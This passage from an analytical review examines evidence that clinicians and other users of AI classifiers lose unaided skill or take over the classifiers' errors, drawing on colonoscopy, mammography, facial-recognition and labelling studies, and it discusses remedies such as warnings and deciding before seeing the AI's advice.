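Only the second form requires a model. Without one, someone can still learn which kidneys were obstructed by comparing ultrasound images with the results of later scans. SickKids attributes Rickard's improvement directly to the model and reports no other changes to her practice. But she also gained three years of experience, and no similar clinician worked without the model for comparison.

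The case meets two of the requirements. It compares Rickard's decisions before and after exposure, and because the trial was silent, she was presumably not relying on the model's answer when she decided. But it lacks a comparison group and a known error. The share of children who had the scan fell from 80% to 58%, which is an improvement only if the 22 in every 100 who no longer had it did not need it. If the model regularly underrated one kind of obstruction and Rickard had adopted this error, some of those 22 would be children with that kind of obstruction, and the fall would look the same. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow up the children whose kidneys the model tended to misjudge.

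Kwong's team classifies induced belief revision as a bias, even though it seems to have helped in this case. They suggest limiting a clinician's exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the critical care. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the team is moving to clinical trials. If a trial used Rickard's current practice as its baseline, the model might appear to add little because she had already learned from it.

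### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is easier to study because clinics routinely record what each doctor finds. An endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can develop into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

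Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. It was on for some dates and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from three months after it, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

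Before the AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of a finding were 31% lower.

The doctors had spent an average of nearly 28 years in the profession and did only 734 examinations with the system in the period analysed, or about 39 each, so they can hardly have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. A change of habit, such as waiting for the system to mark something, is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that over-reliance on the AI left doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in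 which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A general fall in unaided detection would count as deskilling whatever the mechanism.

### What else changed that winter?

All the later examinations took place after the AI was introduced, so the study cannot separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season and the mix of patients may have contributed.

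The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. These patients may be less likely to have adenomas. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

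Rosenbluth suggests in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors doing twice as many colonoscopies may have paid less attention to each one. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and screening examinations had stopped for most of the second period, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the count did.

The examinations with the AI switched on provide another clue. In those, doctors found an adenoma or a cancer 25.3% of the time, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. An earlier randomised trial had found that this system raises detection by about a fifth. If the patients had been the same and the doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, one would expect an aided rate of about

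28.4% × 1.2 ≈ 34%

The actual rate was nearly 9 points lower. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had also begun to inspect the bowel less thoroughly with the AI on, or the system helped much less than in the trial. Adjusting for patients' characteristics did not fully remove the gap between the aided rate and the earlier one, though the remaining gap could be due to chance.

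Someone who saw only the second period would conclude that AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the control group also used AI in their other examinations and had become worse at working without it.

Detection fell most at the centres with the highest starting rates. At the centre that started highest, it dropped by 12.1 points from 39.7%. Rates that are unusually high in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, which could explain this pattern but not why detection fell at all four centres.

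### Which polyps did the doctors miss?

Budzyń and colleagues counted the growths that doctors found but did not examine which kinds the AI tends to miss, so their study does not show whether the doctors adopted the AI's errors by starting to miss the same kinds. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before and after the AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The drop in detection may therefore have been mainly in less advanced adenomas, but the counts of serious growths are too small to be sure.

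Sessile serrated lesions would be a good place to look for an adopted error. They look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and some lead to cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes AI's benefit in detecting them as smaller or inconsistent. An endoscopist used to looking for the system's marks might start to overlook these lesions even with the system off. But the Polish study excluded them from its detection rate to match older research linking that rate to cancer.

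In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise the problem of serrated lesions and worry that doctors are learning to look for AI markings instead of polyps. Budzyń and two colleagues agree in their reply that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. Deskilling and adoption of the AI's errors therefore both predict a greater loss for serrated lesions. To tell the two apart, researchers would need another kind of lesion that is just as hard for people to find but that the AI marks reliably. Deskilled doctors would miss more of both kinds, while doctors who had adopted the AI's error would miss more of only the kind it leaves unmarked. A second endoscopist would also have to examine the same patients, because polyps that the first one missed do not appear in the records.

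In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors had shifted their attention, and call this skill reallocation. When an AI helps detect polyps, a doctor may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. This could be harmless while the AI works, but dangerous if nobody keeps up the skill of searching without it. The idea is hard to check against the Polish data, which do not include inspection times. In their reply, Budzyń and his colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

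### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used a detection system, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each of these three phases. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

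*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations over three years at one hospital in Japan, where half of the examination rooms had an AI system. There were 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked unaided | On days with the AI off, while still using it on others | After removal of the AI | In rooms without the AI, while others had it |
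| Finding that counted | An adenoma or a cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | An adenoma |
| Unaided detection, experienced or high-detecting doctors | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | Improved |
| Unaided detection, less experienced or low-detecting doctors | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after | No significant change |

The Norwegian result conflicts with the Polish one less than it appears to in the table. For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a decline of that size. It also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly detected fewer small adenomas, a similar decline in Norway could have gone unnoticed.

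Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People might be less vigilant without the aid only while they still have it on other days, and recover once it is gone. If so, the loss of vigilance is temporary, but it would affect any clinic where the system is sometimes unavailable.

The less experienced Norwegians' detection was almost the same before and after (adjusted odds ratio 1.03), though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Learning could have hidden a decline, because the group entered the last phase an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors at that stage normally improve with practice. A comparison group of trainees who never used the AI would have shown whether it did.

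*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the study came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but inexperience cannot explain why the two studies' results differ, because the Polish study included no inexperienced endoscopists.

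*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas without the AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the system distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, a harm that would occur while they are using it. But it would be surprising if distraction made experienced doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the patients in the two groups may have differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

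None of the three colonoscopy studies meets all the requirements. All three include unaided examinations and some record of detection before doctors began using the AI, but none identifies the AI's characteristic errors or follows a separate group of doctors who never used it.

### The longer record in mammography

For years before the current generation of AI, American radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and about 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They cleared between 91% and 92% of healthy women either way.

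Some of the radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, and their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. This suggests that they followed the software or searched less while it was running, although the study did not assign mammograms at random. It also suggests that much of the harm occurred only while they were using the software. If they had missed the same cancers when reading alone, their aided and unaided results would not have differed. The study can't rule out a smaller lasting effect, because it did not compare their unaided reading with their reading before they first used the software.

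An average over all readers can hide the fact that some of them miss more cancers when they use the software. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the software. With its help, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancer from healthy tissue caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. The six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers when they used it. This laboratory result concerns performance while the software is in use.

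The strongest evidence that following a classifier need not make screening worse comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with the highest. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

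If radiologists had widely accepted the program's misses without making up for them elsewhere, interval cancers should have risen. They did not, although the margin of error allows for a moderate increase. Interval cancers of one type that the program tends to miss could also have risen, offset by a larger fall in other types.

MASAI cannot show whether radiologists adopted the program's errors, because it was designed to compare two ways of screening. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any error they had adopted would raise misses in both, and the comparison would not reveal it. Budzyń and colleagues see the same difficulty in the colonoscopy trials. A test of adoption needs a control group of radiologists who have never worked with the AI, rather than a control group of patients examined without it.

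### Work outside medicine

Field studies that measure users' errors are rare outside medicine. One of the few examined a London police trial of cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) followed 42 matches that the system proposed. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to act on 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them were the wrong person.

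The officers therefore accepted at least 14 false matches, even though comparing the two faces was part of their job. They also rejected more than a third of the system's proposals, so they did not simply obey it. Some of the errors may reflect how hard it is to match an unfamiliar face, even without a machine. The report has no figures on how the same officers compared faces before or after the trial, so it is evidence only about whether they followed the system while using it.

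A technical fault in a child-protection system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions closer to an experiment. Call workers there use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, and for a time the system showed wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the workers' decisions with both the scores they had seen and the correct ones. The workers' decisions had moved towards the scores once the tool was in use, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

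The tool's errors are known, and the researchers had decisions from before it arrived, but the study has no later phase in which the workers decided without it. The workers also had information that the tool did not use, such as what the caller had said. Someone who labels photographs has the same picture as the classifier and little else, so the classifier's mistakes are harder to catch. The task did not involve images, so the result shows only that experienced staff can resist some wrong advice.

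There seems to be no published field study in baggage screening, content review or wildlife photography that follows users from working with a classifier to working without one. Wildlife projects would be a practical place to run one because mistakes carry little risk, many volunteers label the same pictures, and a project can measure which animals its classifier confuses at each camera location. The project could hide the classifier's labels from some volunteers throughout and from the others after a few weeks, then compare how the two groups label the animals the classifier gets wrong.

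## What is lost when the human checker shares the machine's errors?

Organisations have people check a classifier's labels to catch its mistakes. This works only to the extent that the person and the classifier err on different images. A checker who shares the classifier's errors may be as accurate overall as any other and still catch far fewer of its mistakes. This is an inference, as no field study has directly measured whether people adopt a classifier's errors.

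### Two observers who are each right 90% of the time

Take the earlier example of a person and a classifier who each mislabel 10% of the images, and suppose that every image shows either a spider or a crab. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the images, so the person catches nine of every ten classifier errors. If their errors overlap with an error consistency of κ and both have the error rate e, then

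share on which both are wrong = e² + κ × e × (1 − e)

With κ = 0.5, the person and the classifier are both wrong on 5.5% of images, and the person catches only 45 of every 100 classifier errors. When there are only two possible labels and both are wrong, they give the same answer, so nothing draws attention to the mistake. The table shows the result for 1,000 images.

| | Independent errors | κ = 0.5 |
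|---|---|---|
| Images the person gets wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Images the classifier gets wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Images both get wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Images on which they disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Errors left if an expert correctly settles every disagreement | 10 | 55 |

The pair with overlapping errors looks better in daily use because it agrees on 91% of images instead of 82% and sends half as many to the expert. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would choose this pair, even though it lets through more than five times as many errors. Testing the person's accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference.

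Higher accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. If the classifier's and the checker's error rates both fell to 1%, a checker with independent errors would miss 1% of the classifier's mistakes, but a checker with a κ of 0.5 would still miss about half.

This case is more severe than any in the tissue experiments. Judging by their unaided answers, people who had used the AI would still have caught at least two-thirds of its mistakes, while the comparison groups would have caught 93% to 99%.

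### When the checker supplies the reference labels

An audit measures a classifier's accuracy by comparing its labels with reference labels, which often come from people. If the person with a κ of 0.5 supplies them, 55 of the classifier's 100 errors are scored as correct, and 45 of its correct answers are scored as errors because the person got those images wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore 91%, close to the true 90%, but more than half of the real errors are missing from the list that developers would use to improve the classifier. If the person's errors were independent of the classifier's, the measured accuracy would be too low, at 82%, but the list would include 90 of the 100 real errors.

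Developers may also use the reference labels to train the next version of the classifier. Suppose the current version's 100 errors are the 100 beach spiders in the collection. A person with independent errors calls about 10 of them crabs, so most of the beach spiders' labels would still be right. But a person with a κ of 0.5 calls 55 of them crabs. A new classifier trained on those labels would learn the old error, because "crab" would be the most common label for beach spiders.

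Adding more people with the same tendency makes this worse. If each of five people mislabels 55% of beach spiders, and their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 59% of them. If each mislabels only 10%, the vote is wrong on about 1%.

Experiments on labelling text show that machine suggestions can strongly influence reference labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label passages from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, the labels were 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each passage, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4, while others worked without them.

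The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. In the human labels, the theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of the 200 passages when people worked without suggestions and to 19 when they worked with them.

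These people could see the suggestions while they worked, so the result is evidence of following, not adoption. The task also had no clear right answers, and GPT-4 may have suggested some reasonable themes that people working alone had overlooked. But anyone auditing GPT-4 with the assisted labels would still have graded it partly against its own answers.

Other text studies give mixed results. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that grammatical labels based on a program's output were worse than labels based on human work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people corrected fewer machine errors when they had to supply the right answer for each suggestion they marked as wrong. By contrast, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that suggestions made students' labels more accurate and consistent, and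 that the students corrected many of the model's mistakes.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) comes closer to testing whether people adopt a model's errors. The three experts who received suggestions agreed with the model more than the two who did not. After the suggestions stopped, the difference persisted in one of the two sets of texts and faded in the other. This evidence is weak because the study had only five experts, and greater agreement with the model doesn't show that they repeated its mistakes.

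### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can also mislead a person who sees the classifier's answer and tries to combine it with their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor's flag only repeats the AI's, the probability remains 6.5%. A doctor who assumes that the flags are independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect, will be far too confident.

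Amin and colleagues' model covers the general case, in which a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence, or cues. The AI also has some cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has:

λ = cues that both have / all of the AI's cues

Let τ₀ be the strength of what is known before either looks at the case, and τ_H and τ_A the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence. The person's average squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) when working alone. If the person treats the AI's evidence as independent, the error with the AI's help is

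1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error that would result if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. When λ is below one half, the AI always helps, because most of its evidence is new to the person. When λ is above one half, it helps only if

τ_A > (2λ − 1) × (τ₀ + τ_H)

Suppose the person has 100 cues, the prior knowledge is worth another 100, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's cues. Counting strength in units of 100 cues, the formulas give these errors:

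| The AI's cues | Person alone | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 90 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 150 | 0.500 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

The AI with 30 cues slightly increases the person's error, although 10 of its cues are new to the person. If the person had used the same advice ideally, the error would have fallen to 0.491, so the harm comes from counting the shared evidence twice. The AI starts to help at about 67 cues, and above about 111 it does better alone than the person does with its help. If the overlap were above three-quarters, the person with the AI would never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

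This result is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It assumes that the person knows how reliable each source is and is wrong only about how the sources are related. In the model, the AI's errors are random noise that shrinks as it gathers cues, whereas a classifier that always labels spiders on beaches as crabs may keep doing so however many pictures it learns from. The model therefore leaves out systematic errors, which are the kind people could adopt.

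It is also unclear how large λ would be for pictures. A person and a classifier may use different features of the same image. Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a fairly stable property of a field, but note that it can change if people shift their attention. If users began to rely on the classifier's cues instead of their own, λ would rise, and advice that once helped them might start to harm them.

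### Do people's errors become more alike?

AI help could also make users' errors more alike, which would weaken second opinions. He, Li and colleagues (2025, *Tool and tutor?*, later revised as *Tool and Trainer?*) tested this with 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees attended a workshop on ten lung cancer cases, then judged 30 CT scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly split them into four groups of 84, which had AI help only in the workshop, only while judging the scans, both times or not at all. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

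To measure shared errors, the researchers took each scan that a trainee got wrong, counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, and averaged these counts. Higher accuracy alone lowers this score, because there are fewer errors overall. The table therefore includes the score expected if each group's errors were spread evenly over the scans, which is 83 times the group's error rate. The last column shows how far the accuracy of three-person majority votes fell below what independent errors would give.

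| AI help | Accuracy | Shared-error score | Score if errors were spread evenly | Shortfall of majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 5.1 points |
| In training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 6.4 points |
| In use only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 2.3 points |
| In both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 2.0 points |

Trainees who had the AI while judging the scans made errors that were less alike, even after accounting for their higher accuracy. Those who had it only during training became more accurate without it. Their shared-error score fell mostly because of that improvement, but the shortfall of majority votes grew. Trainees who had the AI only while judging the scans raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers than those without AI.

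In a second experiment with 240 trainees, one group used the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the last 15. On the last 15, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had the AI, and its shared-error score was 18.4, compared with 31.9. He and colleagues conclude that earlier use of the AI made errors more varied. But each score is nearly twice what an even spread of that group's errors would give, so higher accuracy could account for the whole difference. The gain in accuracy is still valuable, and it shows that people can learn something useful from a classifier's labels.

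Neither experiment shows whether trainees adopted the AI's errors. The shared-error score compares people with one another. It could fall because fewer people erred on the 25 scans the AI got right, even if more people erred on the five it got wrong. He and colleagues report agreement with the AI's mistakes only for trainees who could see its advice. In the first experiment, these trainees gave its wrong answer about a third of the time.

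### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias.

The duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed high-risk areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) counts medical devices among these products. It also says the high-risk rules will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so some diagnostic programs now in use may be exempt.

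The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged. But it allows limits on some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14, when other EU safety law covering a product provides at least equal protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

Making people aware of automation bias is meant to stop them from following a system's wrong answers, but it does not address errors they have already adopted. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person has a 10% chance of accepting a false match, and their errors are independent, both will accept it 1% of the time. If sharing the system's errors raises each person's chance to 55%, and their decisions are otherwise independent,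 both will accept it about 30% of the time.

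## What keeps people from taking over the errors?

Warning people that the AI can be wrong probably reduces adoption of its errors but does not prevent it. Researchers seem to have tried only one other measure against adoption itself, having people work alone first, and it gave no clear protection. Most studies of other remedies measure only whether people follow wrong advice while they can see it.

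### Three experiments with warnings

In 2026, Vicente and Matute used the tissue task again, with an AI that was wrong on one kind of sample, which made ten of its 60 labels (16.7%) incorrect. The groups differed in what they read before starting.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third only that the system helps doctors. In the second, half the participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but never saw the AI's labels. The table shows how often each group misjudged the problem samples. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

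| Experiment and group | People | Aided phase | Unaided phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First: no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third: warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% (no labels) | 6% |

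The first experiment gives only weak evidence about adoption. The three groups differed over the experiment as a whole (p = 0.024), but only one pairwise comparison was significant. In the second half of the aided phase, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read no figure (p = 0.022). In the unaided phase, no two groups differed significantly, and a separate test of all three groups was not significant either (p = 0.129).

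The strict correction for multiple comparisons could still have hidden a real effect. The published means and standard deviations give a difference of 12 points between the "20% wrong" and "no figure" groups in the unaided phase, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22. Vicente and Matute had predicted this difference before collecting the data.

The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups never differed significantly, so the tests don't support the abstract's claim that emphasising the AI's errors reduced both following and adoption more than emphasising its accuracy did. Students who had read no figure made the most errors, even though they later gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, 22% on average. They had a rough idea of how often the AI was wrong, but couldn't tell from that which labels to reject.

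The second experiment supports the abstract's claim that a general warning reduces adoption of the classifier's errors. Warned people made fewer errors across the aided and unaided phases combined (p = 0.005), and the benefit did not detectably differ between phases (p = 0.627). Vicente and Matute did not test the unaided phase separately, but the difference in that phase, calculated from their figures, is 14 points, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 23.

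In the third experiment, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the wrong labels. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced adoption of the errors, because unwarned users made significantly more unaided errors than people who had never had the AI (p = 0.001), while warned users did not (p = 0.485). But these two results don't establish that warned and unwarned users differ, and the direct comparison between them was not significant. The p-value of 0.485 also depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.04, so warned users had probably adopted some of the error too. Their error rate of 15% was exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates.

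The second and third experiments used the same warning and the same kind of problem sample, so it is reasonable to combine their results. In the combined results, the warning reduced unaided errors by about 12 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18. If people in the second experiment would also have misjudged about 6% of the problem samples without ever seeing the AI, the warning removed between half and two-thirds of the extra errors in each experiment.

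The warning had no detectable effect on the evenly split samples. In the second experiment, warned people judged 59% of these samples the AI's way, compared with 66% for unwarned people, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.276). The margin of error is about 11 points, so the warning could have helped as much here as it did on the problem samples.

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students followed the AI more when its error was a false alarm than when it missed the disease, perhaps because a false alarm seems less dangerous. Their two later experiments showed no significant difference.

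### What a warning leaves out

These warnings told people that the AI made mistakes, but not on which kinds of images. Because a systematic error follows a pattern, a project could describe it to its volunteers, for example by telling them that the classifier often labels spiders on beaches as crabs. This might work better than a general warning, because people would know which labels to check. None of the three experiments included such a warning.

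It might also do less damage to people's trust in correct labels. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues, in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. This loss of trust would be hard to detect in the tissue task, because people judge most of the samples correctly without help.

Warnings have also failed in other tasks. In a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, people who had read about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong recommendations.

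### Deciding before seeing the advice

People might rely less on a classifier if they had to form their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. The 199 online participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. In about a quarter of the photographs, a simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

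Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation right away. One version of this design also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Three other designs were meant to make people think first. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked out the ingredient.

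| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Together, the three designs made people follow the AI less, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without it. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the designs for this comparison and found no significant differences among them, so the benefit can't be credited to deciding first in particular. Adding the AI's confidence to an explanation made no significant difference either. In the hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations also did little to counter biased advice.

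Participants found it more complex to use the designs that made them think. The benefit of these designs may depend on how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with these designs, compared with 2% when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately. For the others, the rates were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

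People who decide before seeing a classifier's answer can still change their own correct answer afterwards. In Hua and colleagues' study, participants judged each pair of faces before seeing the system's answer, and its errors still made them less accurate.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people adopt fewer of a classifier's errors when they decide before seeing its label. They could, because they would keep applying their own rule and would notice when the classifier disagreed. But if they assumed that the classifier was right, they could also learn the wrong label when they noticed the disagreement. Each participant in the meal experiment used two randomly chosen designs, so some worked without the AI after using it, but Buçinca and colleagues don't report those people's results separately. The medical-student experiment by Vicente and colleagues can't answer the question either, because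 the label appeared together with the sample.

### Feedback and unaided practice

Feedback might make people less likely to adopt an error, provided it reveals the correct classification. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw whether each patient recovered, but could not tell from this whether the AI had put the patient in the right group. One group of Cabitza and Vicente's medical students learned the correct diagnosis after each case, but the study did not measure whether they adopted a known error.

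When and how people receive an explanation may matter too. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) summarises three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But when they answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they had been right. So answering first may add little to learning if a recommendation follows.

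Regular practice without the classifier is another obvious remedy, but no experiment appears to have tested whether it keeps people from adopting the classifier's errors. Practice alone may not be enough. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 work, the error showed no clear sign of wearing off over ten unaided problem samples. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection fell even though they continued to do some colonoscopies without AI. If someone's decision criterion has shifted, unaided work without feedback gives them little reason to shift it back.

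The case for practice is stronger when the aim is to preserve skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 349 people who had solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and 318 who had solved the same problems alone. Neither group had AI during the test. The control group had a side panel with worked solutions to earlier problems, which also disappeared before the test, to separate the loss of AI help from the distraction of a sudden change on the screen. The harm named in the title is a general loss of unaided performance, and the experiment did not examine whether people repeated particular machine errors.

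The kind of help also matters. Trattner describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. In image labelling, a hint might direct a volunteer to the animal's legs without naming the animal.

### Learning by checking

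In an October 2026 preprint, Trattner proposes that people learn to judge written claims for themselves mainly by checking the evidence. Suppose someone has to decide whether a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement. A person who copies this verdict from an AI assistant gets the answer right without asking whom the trial studied.

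Trattner calls an attempt to answer such a question a "check". In the theory, after every claim, people read a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. A check before the explanation strengthens their grasp of the rule, even if the attempt fails. Reading the explanation without a check adds much less. Whatever they learn fades with time.

If the task allows copying, people check more often when they consider the assistant less reliable. Suppose they have read that it is right on a share r of claims, and have since seen n verdicts, of which m were right. The theory puts its perceived reliability at

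(κ × r + m) / (κ + n)

where κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement is worth to them. If r is 0.8 and κ is 10, perceived reliability starts at 0.8. After 24 correct verdicts it reaches (8 + 24) / 34 ≈ 0.94. A warning therefore loses force if people never see the assistant make a mistake.

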